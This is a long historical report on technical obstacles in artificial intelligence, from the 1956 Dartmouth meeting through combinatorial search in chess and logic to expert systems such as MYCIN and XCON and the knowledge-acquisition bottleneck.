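# Obstacles in the history of artificial intelligence and how researchers overcame them

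## What early AI attempted and where it stalled

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with getting machines to do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them, such as proving a theorem, playing chess or following a conversation. The field got its name in 1955. Since then, a series of technical obstacles has stopped lines of research from reaching their stated aims, for periods ranging from a few years to half a century. The founders expected little trouble of this kind, and their goals explain much about where they got stuck.

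### The Dartmouth meeting

John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a grant application. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their seven topics included language, "neuron nets", self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thought.

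The 1955 Dartmouth proposal acknowledged that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but it said the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". It also pointed out that if a machine can check whether an answer is right, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. The proposal described this method as inefficient and called for a theory to measure how inefficient it was.

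The Rockefeller Foundation paid half of the $14,000 they wanted, according to Judith Hertog, writing in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*. The meeting ran for about eight weeks in the summer of 1956, and it was a looser affair than its later fame suggests. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, reconstructed it from the participants' own notes. Between three and eight people turned up on a typical day. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, a specialist in probability, stayed throughout. One afternoon the group looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary. (It means a rule of thumb; in AI, one that cuts down a search.)

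On 23 July, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired its own connections at random until its four magnetic needles settled in the middle. Ray Solomonoff wrote in his notes that if the device adapted to situation A and then to situation B, adapting to A again took as long as the first time. Trenchard More, another participant, noted that the time the device needed grew exponentially with the number of its units. Ashby's talk had thus raised two of the field's most stubborn problems in its first summer, learning that wipes out earlier learning and searches that grow too fast. According to Solomonoff's notes, McCarthy thought search was the only real problem.

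Nobody found a project that the whole group wanted to work on. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, concluded that the participants did not agree on a theory or method but shared the vision that computers could perform intelligent tasks. Two visitors, however, had brought something more definite.

### Two programs that searched

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation, had designed a program called the Logic Theorist. It proved theorems from the elementary logic in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon first described the program in a RAND report dated 15 June 1956, a few days before the Dartmouth meeting opened.

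The Logic Theorist mostly worked backwards from the statement to be proved, searching for another statement that would be enough to establish it. If the target was B and the program already had the theorem "A implies B", it could prove B by proving A, so A became the new target. If the target was "A implies C" and the program had "A implies B", the new target became "B implies C". At each stage, it also checked whether it could turn a known theorem into the target by substituting one expression for another. When it could, the proof was complete.

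Any target can lead to many new ones, each of which leads to more. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore added heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as setting aside targets that looked too unlike any known theorem. Their paper *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) is a case study of how such heuristics behave in practice. Unlike trying everything in order, a heuristic can rule out the only path to a proof, but it might let the program finish.

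The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, and for theorem 2.85 it found a better proof than the one in the book, as recounted in *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. This was a real achievement for 1956, but it came in a small, tidy domain where every legal step is known in advance and a machine can check each one.

The General Problem Solver was an attempt to build a program that was not limited to one domain. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented a method meant to apply to any problem a person could put in the right form. A *state* is a description of how things stand, and an *operator* is a permitted action that turns one state into another. The user supplies a starting state, a goal state and the operators, along with some indication of which operators help with which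 kinds of difference between states. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an operator that reduces it. If the operator does not apply yet, making it apply becomes a subgoal, which the program treats in the same way. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

*General Problem Solver*, a teaching page on the program, works through a logic problem in which the program must turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The program first swaps the two halves, which are in the wrong order. The left half now contains an "if" where the goal has an "or". The program tries a rule that does not fit, and abandons it because making it fit would be no easier than the task it already has. It then finds a rule that rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q". Swapping P and Q completes the solution, which took sixteen goals to make three changes.

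Reducing the differences between the current state and the goal works well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. The method did not carry over to problems of realistic size because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. If ten operators apply at every step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Comparing differences narrows the search, but this helps only if reducing a difference brings the goal closer, and many problems require moving away from the goal first.

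A person also had to write out the program's states and operators. That takes a page for a logic exercise, but it is hard to say where the list would end for cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. By the 1970s many researchers had decided that programs lacked knowledge more than reasoning power, and they turned to ways of writing knowledge down, which brought new obstacles.

### Rules or weights

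Both programs are examples of symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying explicit, human-written rules to symbols. The approach is attractive because a person can find and fix a bad rule by reading the rules, and the program can list the steps that led to its answer. But it only works if somebody knows the rules and can write them down.

The rival idea was to let the machine learn. The behaviour of a learned system comes mainly from numbers that a procedure adjusts using data or experience. The most important kind is the neural network, named for a loose analogy with brain cells. It consists of simple units, each of which receives some numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a fixed transformation to the total. In the simplest case, the unit outputs 1 if the total is above some threshold and 0 if it isn't.

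A unit might have three light sensors as inputs, weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5. If the first and third sensors see light, the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The total is 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the unit outputs 1. But the right answer might have been 0. *Training* means adjusting the weights to make such mistakes less likely. Lowering the weights on the two active inputs by 0.25 each brings the total for the same picture to 0.4, so the unit outputs 0. Repeating this over many examples may lead the unit to sort pictures correctly, even though nobody wrote a rule for sorting them. Such a rule is also hard to read from the trained weights, because a weight of 0.35 does not stand for any particular fact.

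Researchers pursued both symbolic AI and learning networks from the start, and some worked on both. Minsky built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets and wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject before becoming a leading figure of symbolic AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. But symbolic AI came to dominate the field's institutions. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh points out that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, were AI specialists (McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon), and that all four favoured the symbolic approach. By 1983 a standard textbook by Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, which Haigh quotes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications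 of the ACM, on the ground that no such attempt had had any success. That was a defensible judgment of the results so far, but a badly mistaken guide to what students should learn next.

### The winters, and the argument about them

Histories of AI often focus on funding instead of ideas, describing a cycle of booms and "AI winters", periods of reduced funding for and confidence in AI research. The setbacks they usually cite begin in 1966, when a critical report from a scientific panel known as ALPAC led American agencies to stop funding machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile review of AI for a British research council. That same year, the US Congress barred ARPA, the defence research agency that had funded the leading American laboratories, from supporting work without a direct military use. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems (programs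 that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules) collapsed. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 conference panel. Introducing the panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which AI companies fail, sponsors withdraw and everybody hurriedly renames their projects. McDermott noted that some people were already using the name, which they took from the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

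Almost everyone accepts that the United States and Britain had an AI winter in the late 1980s, though South Korean funding rose in those years. Historians disagree about the 1970s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual account, in which disappointed governments withdrew their money and the decade saw the first winter. Nilsson (2009), in *Boomtimes*, instead describes a boom from roughly 1975 to 1985. He grants that Lighthill's report and the American restrictions hurt basic research, but argues that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Haigh goes further and denies that there was a first winter at all. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*,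 prefers to count booms, using a scheme from Japanese researchers in which the present one is the third.

Haigh's figures count people interested in AI, including students who joined in 1977, so they don't measure research funding such as MIT's contract. Nilsson's claim is about funding and directly challenges the usual story. It is also harder to dismiss as the view of someone the cuts had missed, because Nilsson worked at SRI, a Californian laboratory whose robot project lost its ARPA funding. The cuts were probably real but limited to a handful of famous laboratories, whose members, as Haigh observes, gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

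Losses of funding and technical obstacles are different things, and they often came at different times, so funding levels are weak evidence of how hard a problem was or whether it was close to being solved. The participants at Dartmouth were discussing exponential search in 1956, seventeen years before Lighthill cited the combinatorial explosion in his criticism of the field. Congress restricted ARPA in 1973 largely because of concerns, sharpened by the Vietnam War, about military influence on universities. Some of the most useful work was done while funding was shrinking. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, shows that statistical methods had taken over language processing by about 1992, well into the winter, when attendance at AI conferences was still falling.

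### How an obstacle ends

An obstacle can end in one of three ways. It is *solved* if researchers remove it as originally stated. In the 1970s researchers had no widely accepted way to adjust the weights in a network with several layers, because an error at the output might come from any of the weights. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in the journal *Nature* how to work out each weight's share of the error. This solved the problem, though researchers later ran into new ones with very deep networks.

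An obstacle is *bypassed* if another method makes it irrelevant. Researchers once assumed that a machine could not transcribe speech without a great store of written knowledge about language and the world. A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek instead had a computer estimate, from a large body of text, how likely each word was to follow another, and used those estimates to choose between words that sounded alike. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence.

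An obstacle is *reduced* if it gets smaller but part of it remains. Heuristics reduced the number of sequences a program had to search. Suppose a rule of thumb leaves three operators worth trying at each step instead of ten. Twelve steps then give about 530,000 sequences, which a computer can manage, instead of a trillion. The growth is still exponential, so a long enough problem will be too large to search.

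Whether an obstacle counts as solved or avoided depends partly on how it is worded. IBM's group went a long way towards solving the problem of transcribing speech, but it avoided the problem of writing down what a listener knows. This report uses the wording researchers used at the time, because otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the hard part never mattered. The obstacles appear roughly in the order in which researchers overcame them, starting with the one McCarthy thought was the only real problem.

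## Too many possibilities to search: chess and logical proof, 1950 to 2001

Chess attracted researchers because its rules are short, a win is easy to recognise, and most people agreed that playing well took thought. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who founded information theory, worked out much of the method for computer chess before there was a machine to run it. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) showed why a computer can't calculate the game to the end. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves each gives 10^120. A machine checking one of these every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

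The same arithmetic applies to any search. The *branching factor*, b, is the number of choices at each step, and the *depth*, d, is the number of steps the program looks ahead. A full search ends in b^d positions. Chess programmers measure depth in *plies*, where a ply is one move by one side. With 35 legal moves in each position, eight plies (four moves by each player) lead to 35^8, or about 2.25 trillion, final positions. For a whole game of 80 plies, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives about 10^123. Every extra ply multiplies the work by 35, so a computer 35 times as fast can look only one ply further ahead.

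### Minimax, alpha-beta and A*

Shannon proposed searching only a few plies ahead and scoring the resulting positions with an *evaluation function*, a formula that needs no further search. His example adds up White's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), takes off half a point for each weakness among the pawns, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move White has, and then subtracts Black's total, calculated the same way. A king counts 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else. The formula only makes sense in a quiet position, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is briefly a queen ahead.

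*Minimax* uses these estimates to choose a move. The program assumes that White will pick the move with the highest score and that Black will pick the reply with the lowest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. After Black's best replies, the three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1, even if another move could score higher against a weaker reply. In a deeper search, the program applies the same rule level by level, working back from the final positions.

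Minimax alone examines every one of those positions. *Alpha-beta pruning*, which several people including McCarthy arrived at in the late 1950s, gets the same answer by examining far fewer. Suppose the program has examined all three replies to White's first move and scored the move +1. The first reply it tries to the second move scores −2. Black can choose that reply or a better one, so the second move is worth at most −2. That is worse for White than the first move, so the program drops the second move without examining the other two replies. If the same happens with the third move, the program has examined five positions instead of nine.

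How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it started with the move worth −7, went on to −6 and left the best move until last, it would have to examine all nine positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. When d is even and the program always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only 2 × b^(d/2) − 1 final positions. With b = 35 and d = 8, that is about 3 million instead of 2.25 trillion. With a random order, it is roughly 2 billion. A program can't identify the best move before searching, but a reasonable guess, such as trying captures first, achieves some of this reduction.

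Alpha-beta uses no knowledge of chess. Unlike the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb, it skips a move only when that move cannot change the result.

Finding a route is easier in one respect, because there is no opponent. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the standard method, *A\** (pronounced "A star"), in 1968, while working on a mobile robot at SRI. For each partial route, the program adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, then extends the route with the smallest total. On a road map, the estimate can be the straight-line distance. A route that has covered 40 km and has an estimated 70 km left totals 110 km, so the program would first extend one that has covered 60 km and has an estimated 30 km left. A* finds the shortest route as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. A good estimate lets the program ignore most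 of the map, but the search can still grow exponentially if the estimate is poor.

### Lighthill's diagnosis and McCarthy's reply

Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, spent two months reading and asking about AI before writing the review that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He singled out one general cause of 25 years of disappointment, a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He described the explosion as an obstacle to any system that organises a large body of knowledge for itself, because the number of ways to group the items grows so fast as items are added. In theorem proving, he wrote, it quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers. In speech recognition, it seemed to limit programs that learned from many speakers to a vocabulary of about ten words.

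Lighthill thought the only methods that worked were "heuristic" ones, in which a program stores a large amount of human experience with the particular problem. He considered their success a setback for AI, since the intelligence came from people. Chess was his main evidence. The best programs played like county club players in England, and masters beat them easily. Their skill came from the people who wrote the evaluation function, while the computer supplied speed and reliability.

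In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that the field had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that researchers normally used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

The notes from Dartmouth show that McCarthy was right that researchers had known about the explosion. But Lighthill had accused them of missing its implications, and knowing that it exists is a weak defence against that. McCarthy's own review gives an example, the General Problem Solver, which it lists among the schemes whose inventors believed that any problem would fit them and published predictions that failed. Lighthill was wrong, though, to suppose that researchers had to choose between blind general methods and human knowledge of the problem. Alpha-beta fits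 neither description, and neither does the method that later made logical search practical.

The two men disagreed less about chess than one might expect. McCarthy thought that refining the existing programs would improve them somewhat, but that master-level play would probably have to wait until people could easily and flexibly put general patterns of position into a program. For instance, a program would need to work out in the abstract how a rook on the seventh rank and a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) support each other, and then apply the result to the current game. He thought chess was worth studying for this reason.

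McCarthy had also bet on computer chess. In 1968 he argued about the subject with David Levy, a Scottish International Master, at an evening hosted by Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. Levy bet that no program would beat him within ten years. According to his account in *The Levy Bet*, by Levy and Newborn (1982), he offered to bet McCarthy £500, and Michie took half of McCarthy's side. McCarthy wrote in the review that he would be disappointed to lose his £250, "though not extremely surprised".

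### Looking deeper

The same review gives a clue to how chess programs improved. Experiments showed that a program's skill depended more on which moves it examined than on its evaluation function, where the first programmers had assumed it lay. A program that blundered had usually failed to examine the right line of play. Programs of the time examined only selected moves, which Shannon had called a type B strategy, as opposed to type A, which examines every move to a fixed depth. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B remained the more popular until the 1970s.

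One remedy was to select moves better, but David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University abandoned selection. From 1973 their program Chess 4.0 examined every legal move down to a fixed depth, using alpha-beta to limit the computation, and beyond that depth followed only captures and a few other forcing moves. Later versions searched one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that had looked best in the previous round. The number of positions grows so steeply with depth that the shallow rounds took little time compared with the final one, and the better ordering saved more time than they took. The program also stored the positions it had scored, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

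In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy explains that he put off playing a formal match because no program was good enough until Chess 4.5 began doing well. In 1978 he played its successor, Chess 4.7, in Toronto. The program ran on one of the most powerful mainframes of the day. Levy won 3½ to 1½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but lost the fourth game. In a 1979 letter that the wiki reprints, he said that McCarthy and Michie paid promptly, as did Seymour Papert of MIT, who had joined the bet later. In December 1989 Levy played a machine called Deep Thought and lost all four games.

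Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Laboratories between those two matches. They used special-purpose circuits instead of software to generate moves, evaluate positions and hold the table of stored positions. Belle won the world computer championship in 1980 and, by the Chessprogramming wiki's count, five North American ones. The computer scientist Theo Pavlidis writes that alpha-beta cut the number of moves Belle had to examine by a factor of more than 1,000, which let it look four moves ahead in a few minutes. At about 160,000 positions a second, Belle could examine some 29 million in three minutes. That is around ten times the theoretical minimum for eight plies, or four moves by each side, so its move ordering must have been quite good.

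Thompson also used Belle to measure how much deeper search improved play, by having it play against itself with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises the results in Elo points, the standard rating scale for chess. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76 per cent. In Thompson's first experiment, which covered depths of three to eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 points. In a second, with Condon, which went to nine plies, the average was 217. Strength seemed to rise almost linearly with depth. If that continued, researchers could eventually produce a world champion by building a fast enough machine, without any new ideas about chess.

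Thompson's experiments used only twenty games per pairing, and Heinz calculated that detecting a gradual decline takes at least a thousand. He therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. Searching seven plies instead of six gained 169 points, while searching twelve instead of eleven gained only 84. So the returns diminish, though the deeper search was still clearly better at every step Heinz tried.

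Lighthill's point about faster computers did not hold for chess. When alpha-beta examines the best moves first, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35) instead of 35. The work still grows exponentially with depth, but computers were also getting faster exponentially, so programs gained depth at a fairly steady rate.

### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's hardware as a student and then moved to IBM, set out to test the idea. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) writes that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. IBM's Deep Blue combined a 30-node supercomputer with 480 of his custom chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions per second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Simon had predicted forty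 years earlier that a computer would be champion within ten years.

Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle. Since each extra ply multiplied the work by six, that speed should have added four plies, and it did. Belle searched about eight plies, and Deep Blue averaged a little over twelve. Deep Blue also followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further.

In a presentation at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the Deep Blue team called the speed of the chip secondary. They wanted to fit every evaluation term found in chess books onto it, along with terms to correct the known weaknesses of computers. The finished evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, compared with the handful of terms in Shannon's formula, and a grandmaster helped the team adjust it. Rough arithmetic suggests that this chess knowledge mattered, because searching deeper would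 probably not have been enough to match Kasparov. Belle's rating was around 2,250, and Heinz's gains for the four steps from eight plies to twelve add up to 415 points. That gives about 2,665, well short of Kasparov's rating of about 2,800. The figures come from different programs and rating lists, so the comparison is only a hint.

McCarthy had therefore been partly right about patterns. Deep Blue had thousands of them, but people had laboriously added them one at a time, and the program could not reason about a rook and a pawn in the abstract. It bypassed the obstacle to master-level chess that McCarthy had described. Writing in *Science* in 1997, he compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing. His complaint was fair with regard to how little the match taught anyone about thinking. The method was also hard to apply to some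 other games, because it needs a modest branching factor and a decent evaluation function. Go offered neither, so programmers there turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing many games out from it.

### Resolution

A chess program can work with an estimate, but a proof has to be complete, and a program often cannot determine when it is halfway through one.

In 1965 John Alan Robinson replaced the many rules of inference in logic textbooks with a single rule suited to machines, called *resolution*. It works on *clauses*, which are lists of alternatives. From "P or Q" and "not P or R", it derives "Q or R", because R must hold if P is true and Q must hold if P is false. To prove a conclusion, a program adds the conclusion's negation to the known facts and keeps resolving clauses until it reaches a contradiction.

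Robinson's method can prove that Socrates is mortal from the facts "Socrates is human" and, for any x, "x is not human or x is mortal". The program first adds the statement "Socrates is not mortal". It then puts Socrates in place of x and resolves the two facts into "Socrates is mortal", which contradicts the added statement. Earlier programs had tried one individual after another in place of x. Robinson's method instead calculates the most general substitution that makes two statements match, a step called *unification*.

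Robinson proved that if a conclusion follows from the facts, resolution can always reach the contradiction eventually. But a thousand clauses make about half a million pairs, and each successful pairing adds a new clause that can be paired with all the others. Nothing indicates which pairings will help reach the contradiction. Extra facts slow the program down even when they are true, which is a problem for a program meant to reason about the world, because nearly all its facts will be irrelevant to the question at hand. If the conclusion does not follow, the search may never stop. Lighthill named resolution among the techniques that the combinatorial explosion had kept from practical use, and added that a set of axioms is an inconvenient way to store knowledge for a working program.

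Researchers narrowed the search with restrictions, such as resolving only pairs of clauses in which at least one descends from the denied conclusion. A small community kept improving these provers after most AI researchers had lost interest. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. The proof took about eight days of computing. Results like this remained rare until language models began to generate the steps of computer-checked proofs.

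### Constraints from dead ends

More useful progress came from a simpler kind of logic, which has a fixed list of variables that can each be true or false, and no "for any x". The *satisfiability problem* is to determine whether some combination of values makes every clause in a given set true. Just fifty variables allow about a quadrillion combinations. Solving this problem can help chip designers find bugs. They write clauses that can all be true only if two versions of a circuit give different outputs for the same input. If no combination of values satisfies the clauses, the versions are equivalent.

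The standard method dates from 1962. The program guesses a value for one variable, works out everything that follows from the guess, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes the most recent guess that still has an untried value. But it keeps no record of why it failed, so it can run into the same contradiction repeatedly. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah of the University of Michigan published GRASP, a solver that works out the cause of each contradiction and adds it to the problem as a new clause.

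Suppose a problem has five variables, A to E. One constraint requires E to be true if A and D are both true, and another requires E to be false in the same case. The solver guesses that A is true, then B, then C, then D. Now E would have to be both true and false. The solver traces the contradiction back to A and D and finds that B and C were not involved, so it adds the clause "not A or not D". It then returns directly to the point where it had chosen only A, concludes that D is false, and continues.

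The older method would have changed D to false and left B and C as they were. If it later had to change B or C, it could try D again and hit the same contradiction, once for each of the four combinations of B and C. With twenty irrelevant variables in between, it might do so a million times. The new clause prevents these repetitions. It is also the clause that resolution produces from the two original constraints. GRASP performs a resolution step when there is evidence from a failure that the result is useful, whereas the provers of the 1960s combined clauses without such evidence.

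In 2001 a group at Princeton published Chaff, a solver that made the idea fast. Solvers spend most of their time checking whether a guess forces other values. Chaff tracks only two of the alternatives in each clause, because a clause can't force anything while two of its alternatives are still possible. It also guesses variables from recently learned clauses first, which keeps the search near the current difficulty. On hard problems it ran ten to a hundred times faster than earlier solvers, including GRASP. Its successors handle industrial problems with millions of variables.

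These solvers are the best answer to Lighthill's claim that only stored human experience can hold back the combinatorial explosion. They receive no information about a circuit beyond its clauses, and they derive the rest from their own failed attempts. Researchers only partly understand why this works so well. Practical problems seem to have a structure that lets a few learned clauses rule out a vast number of combinations, while far smaller, randomly generated problems can defeat the same solvers.

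These methods reduce the explosion but don't eliminate it. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar estimate that even with perfect move ordering, a complete search of chess would still cover about 10^61 positions. Some problems will also always be out of reach for clause-learning solvers, as Armin Haken's 1985 proof shows. Haken considered the statement that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes, and the same statement for larger numbers. He proved that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. Solvers like GRASP and Chaff build their learned clauses by resolution, so they are subject to the same limit. A child can solve the problem by counting, but when it is written out as plain clauses, it can be too hard for these solvers with only a few dozen pigeons.

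## Knowledge written by hand: expert systems and the frame problem, 1965 to 1995

Lighthill criticized AI because the only programs that worked were those into which people had put their own experience of the problem. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum concluded from the same fact that researchers should collect expertise and build it into programs. From 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg developed DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules. It became the model for the expert systems of the next two decades.

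A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses. The chemist must then find an arrangement of atoms that would produce those fragments, and even a small molecule can have thousands of possible arrangements. The DENDRAL program generated candidate structures and tested them against the data, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe in *Expert Systems*. Chemists' rules limited the number of candidates. A ketone, for example, contains a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom, with a combined mass of 28. The molecule can break on either side of this pair, and the pair may stay with either fragment. So if the masses of two fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, both probably include the pair. If a few other signs confirmed this, the program could drop every structure that wasn't a ketone.

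Bobrow and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to interpret spectra hardly changes, so programmers could build it directly into DENDRAL's procedures. This was harder to do in medicine and business, where knowledge changes more.

### How a MYCIN rule fires

MYCIN, also from Stanford, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains how its rules worked. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. One concerns the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. If the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard dye), is rod-shaped and grows in air, the rule gives a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it belongs to this family.

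The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). The doctor's answers have certainty factors too. Suppose the stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape is fairly clear (0.8) and growth in air is doubtful (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, as its confidence in the conditions and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, which gives 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two values X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), so a second rule worth 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.74. A condition at 0.2 or below counts as false, and the rule has no effect.

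MYCIN works backwards from a goal, as the Logic Theorist did. It first tries to establish whether the patient has an organism that needs treatment. It looks for rules that could settle this, then for rules that could settle the conditions of those rules, and so on. When it needs a fact that no rule can supply, such as the site a culture came from, it asks the doctor. The doctor can type WHY to see the reasoning behind a question. Anyone adding a rule can leave out instructions for when to use it, because the program searches for the rules relevant to each goal.

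In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student, and asked each to prescribe treatment. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part.

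The judges found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, but so did those of three of the specialists and the original doctors.

The experiment was careful, but it is better evidence that MYCIN equalled the specialists than that it beat them. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, of which 52 were "acceptable" for MYCIN and 50 for the best specialist. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight judges, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the prescription unacceptable. Everyone worked from a summary that a person had prepared, so MYCIN did not have to examine the patient. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN. A consultation required a long session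 of typing at a terminal, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for bad advice.

### R1 and the cost of keeping it correct

Expert systems had their first big commercial success in configuring computer orders. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, so nearly every order was different. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and work out where everything went. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the AI winter panel) describes how he built a rule-based program called R1 to do it. DEC later renamed the program XCON.

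A typical order had about 90 components and took about a thousand steps to configure, with an average of three options at each step. That makes 3^1000 possible paths, a number with 478 digits. R1 hardly searched, because its rules contained enough knowledge to recognise the right next step, and it never had to undo one. At least in this domain, Feigenbaum's answer to the combinatorial explosion worked well.

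In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them were at a finer level of detail than human configurers normally worked out. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the savings as $25 million a year, while notes from the University of Auckland report DEC's claim of about $40 million. Both figures probably come from the company, but even the lower one would have covered the cost of writing many rules.

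By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. About half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The program still performed well, but it was getting steadily harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier.

Better languages made expert systems easier to update. At AT&T, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) built a configurator for telephone equipment, which they describe in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator*. Its language stored product facts as descriptions, separate from most of the program, and flagged many contradictions automatically. But it didn't reduce how often the system needed updating. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, and the people who understood them still had to explain each change.

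### The bottleneck and brittleness

Feigenbaum called the work of getting knowledge out of experts and into programs "knowledge engineering". According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, he adapted the phrase from Donald Michie's "epistemological engineering". By 1977 he described this work as the bottleneck of the whole field. The *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck* arises because experts know much more than they can list on request, so a program's knowledge grows only as fast as somebody can draw it out of them.

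R1 shows how misleading the early stages could be. In April 1979 it had 250 rules and could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, with special cases taking twice as many as the basic task. McDermott had to get the missing rules by showing experts bad configurations, because asking for the rules directly did not work. When the experts saw a bad configuration, they explained what was wrong with it and usually mentioned several related cases they had not thought of before.

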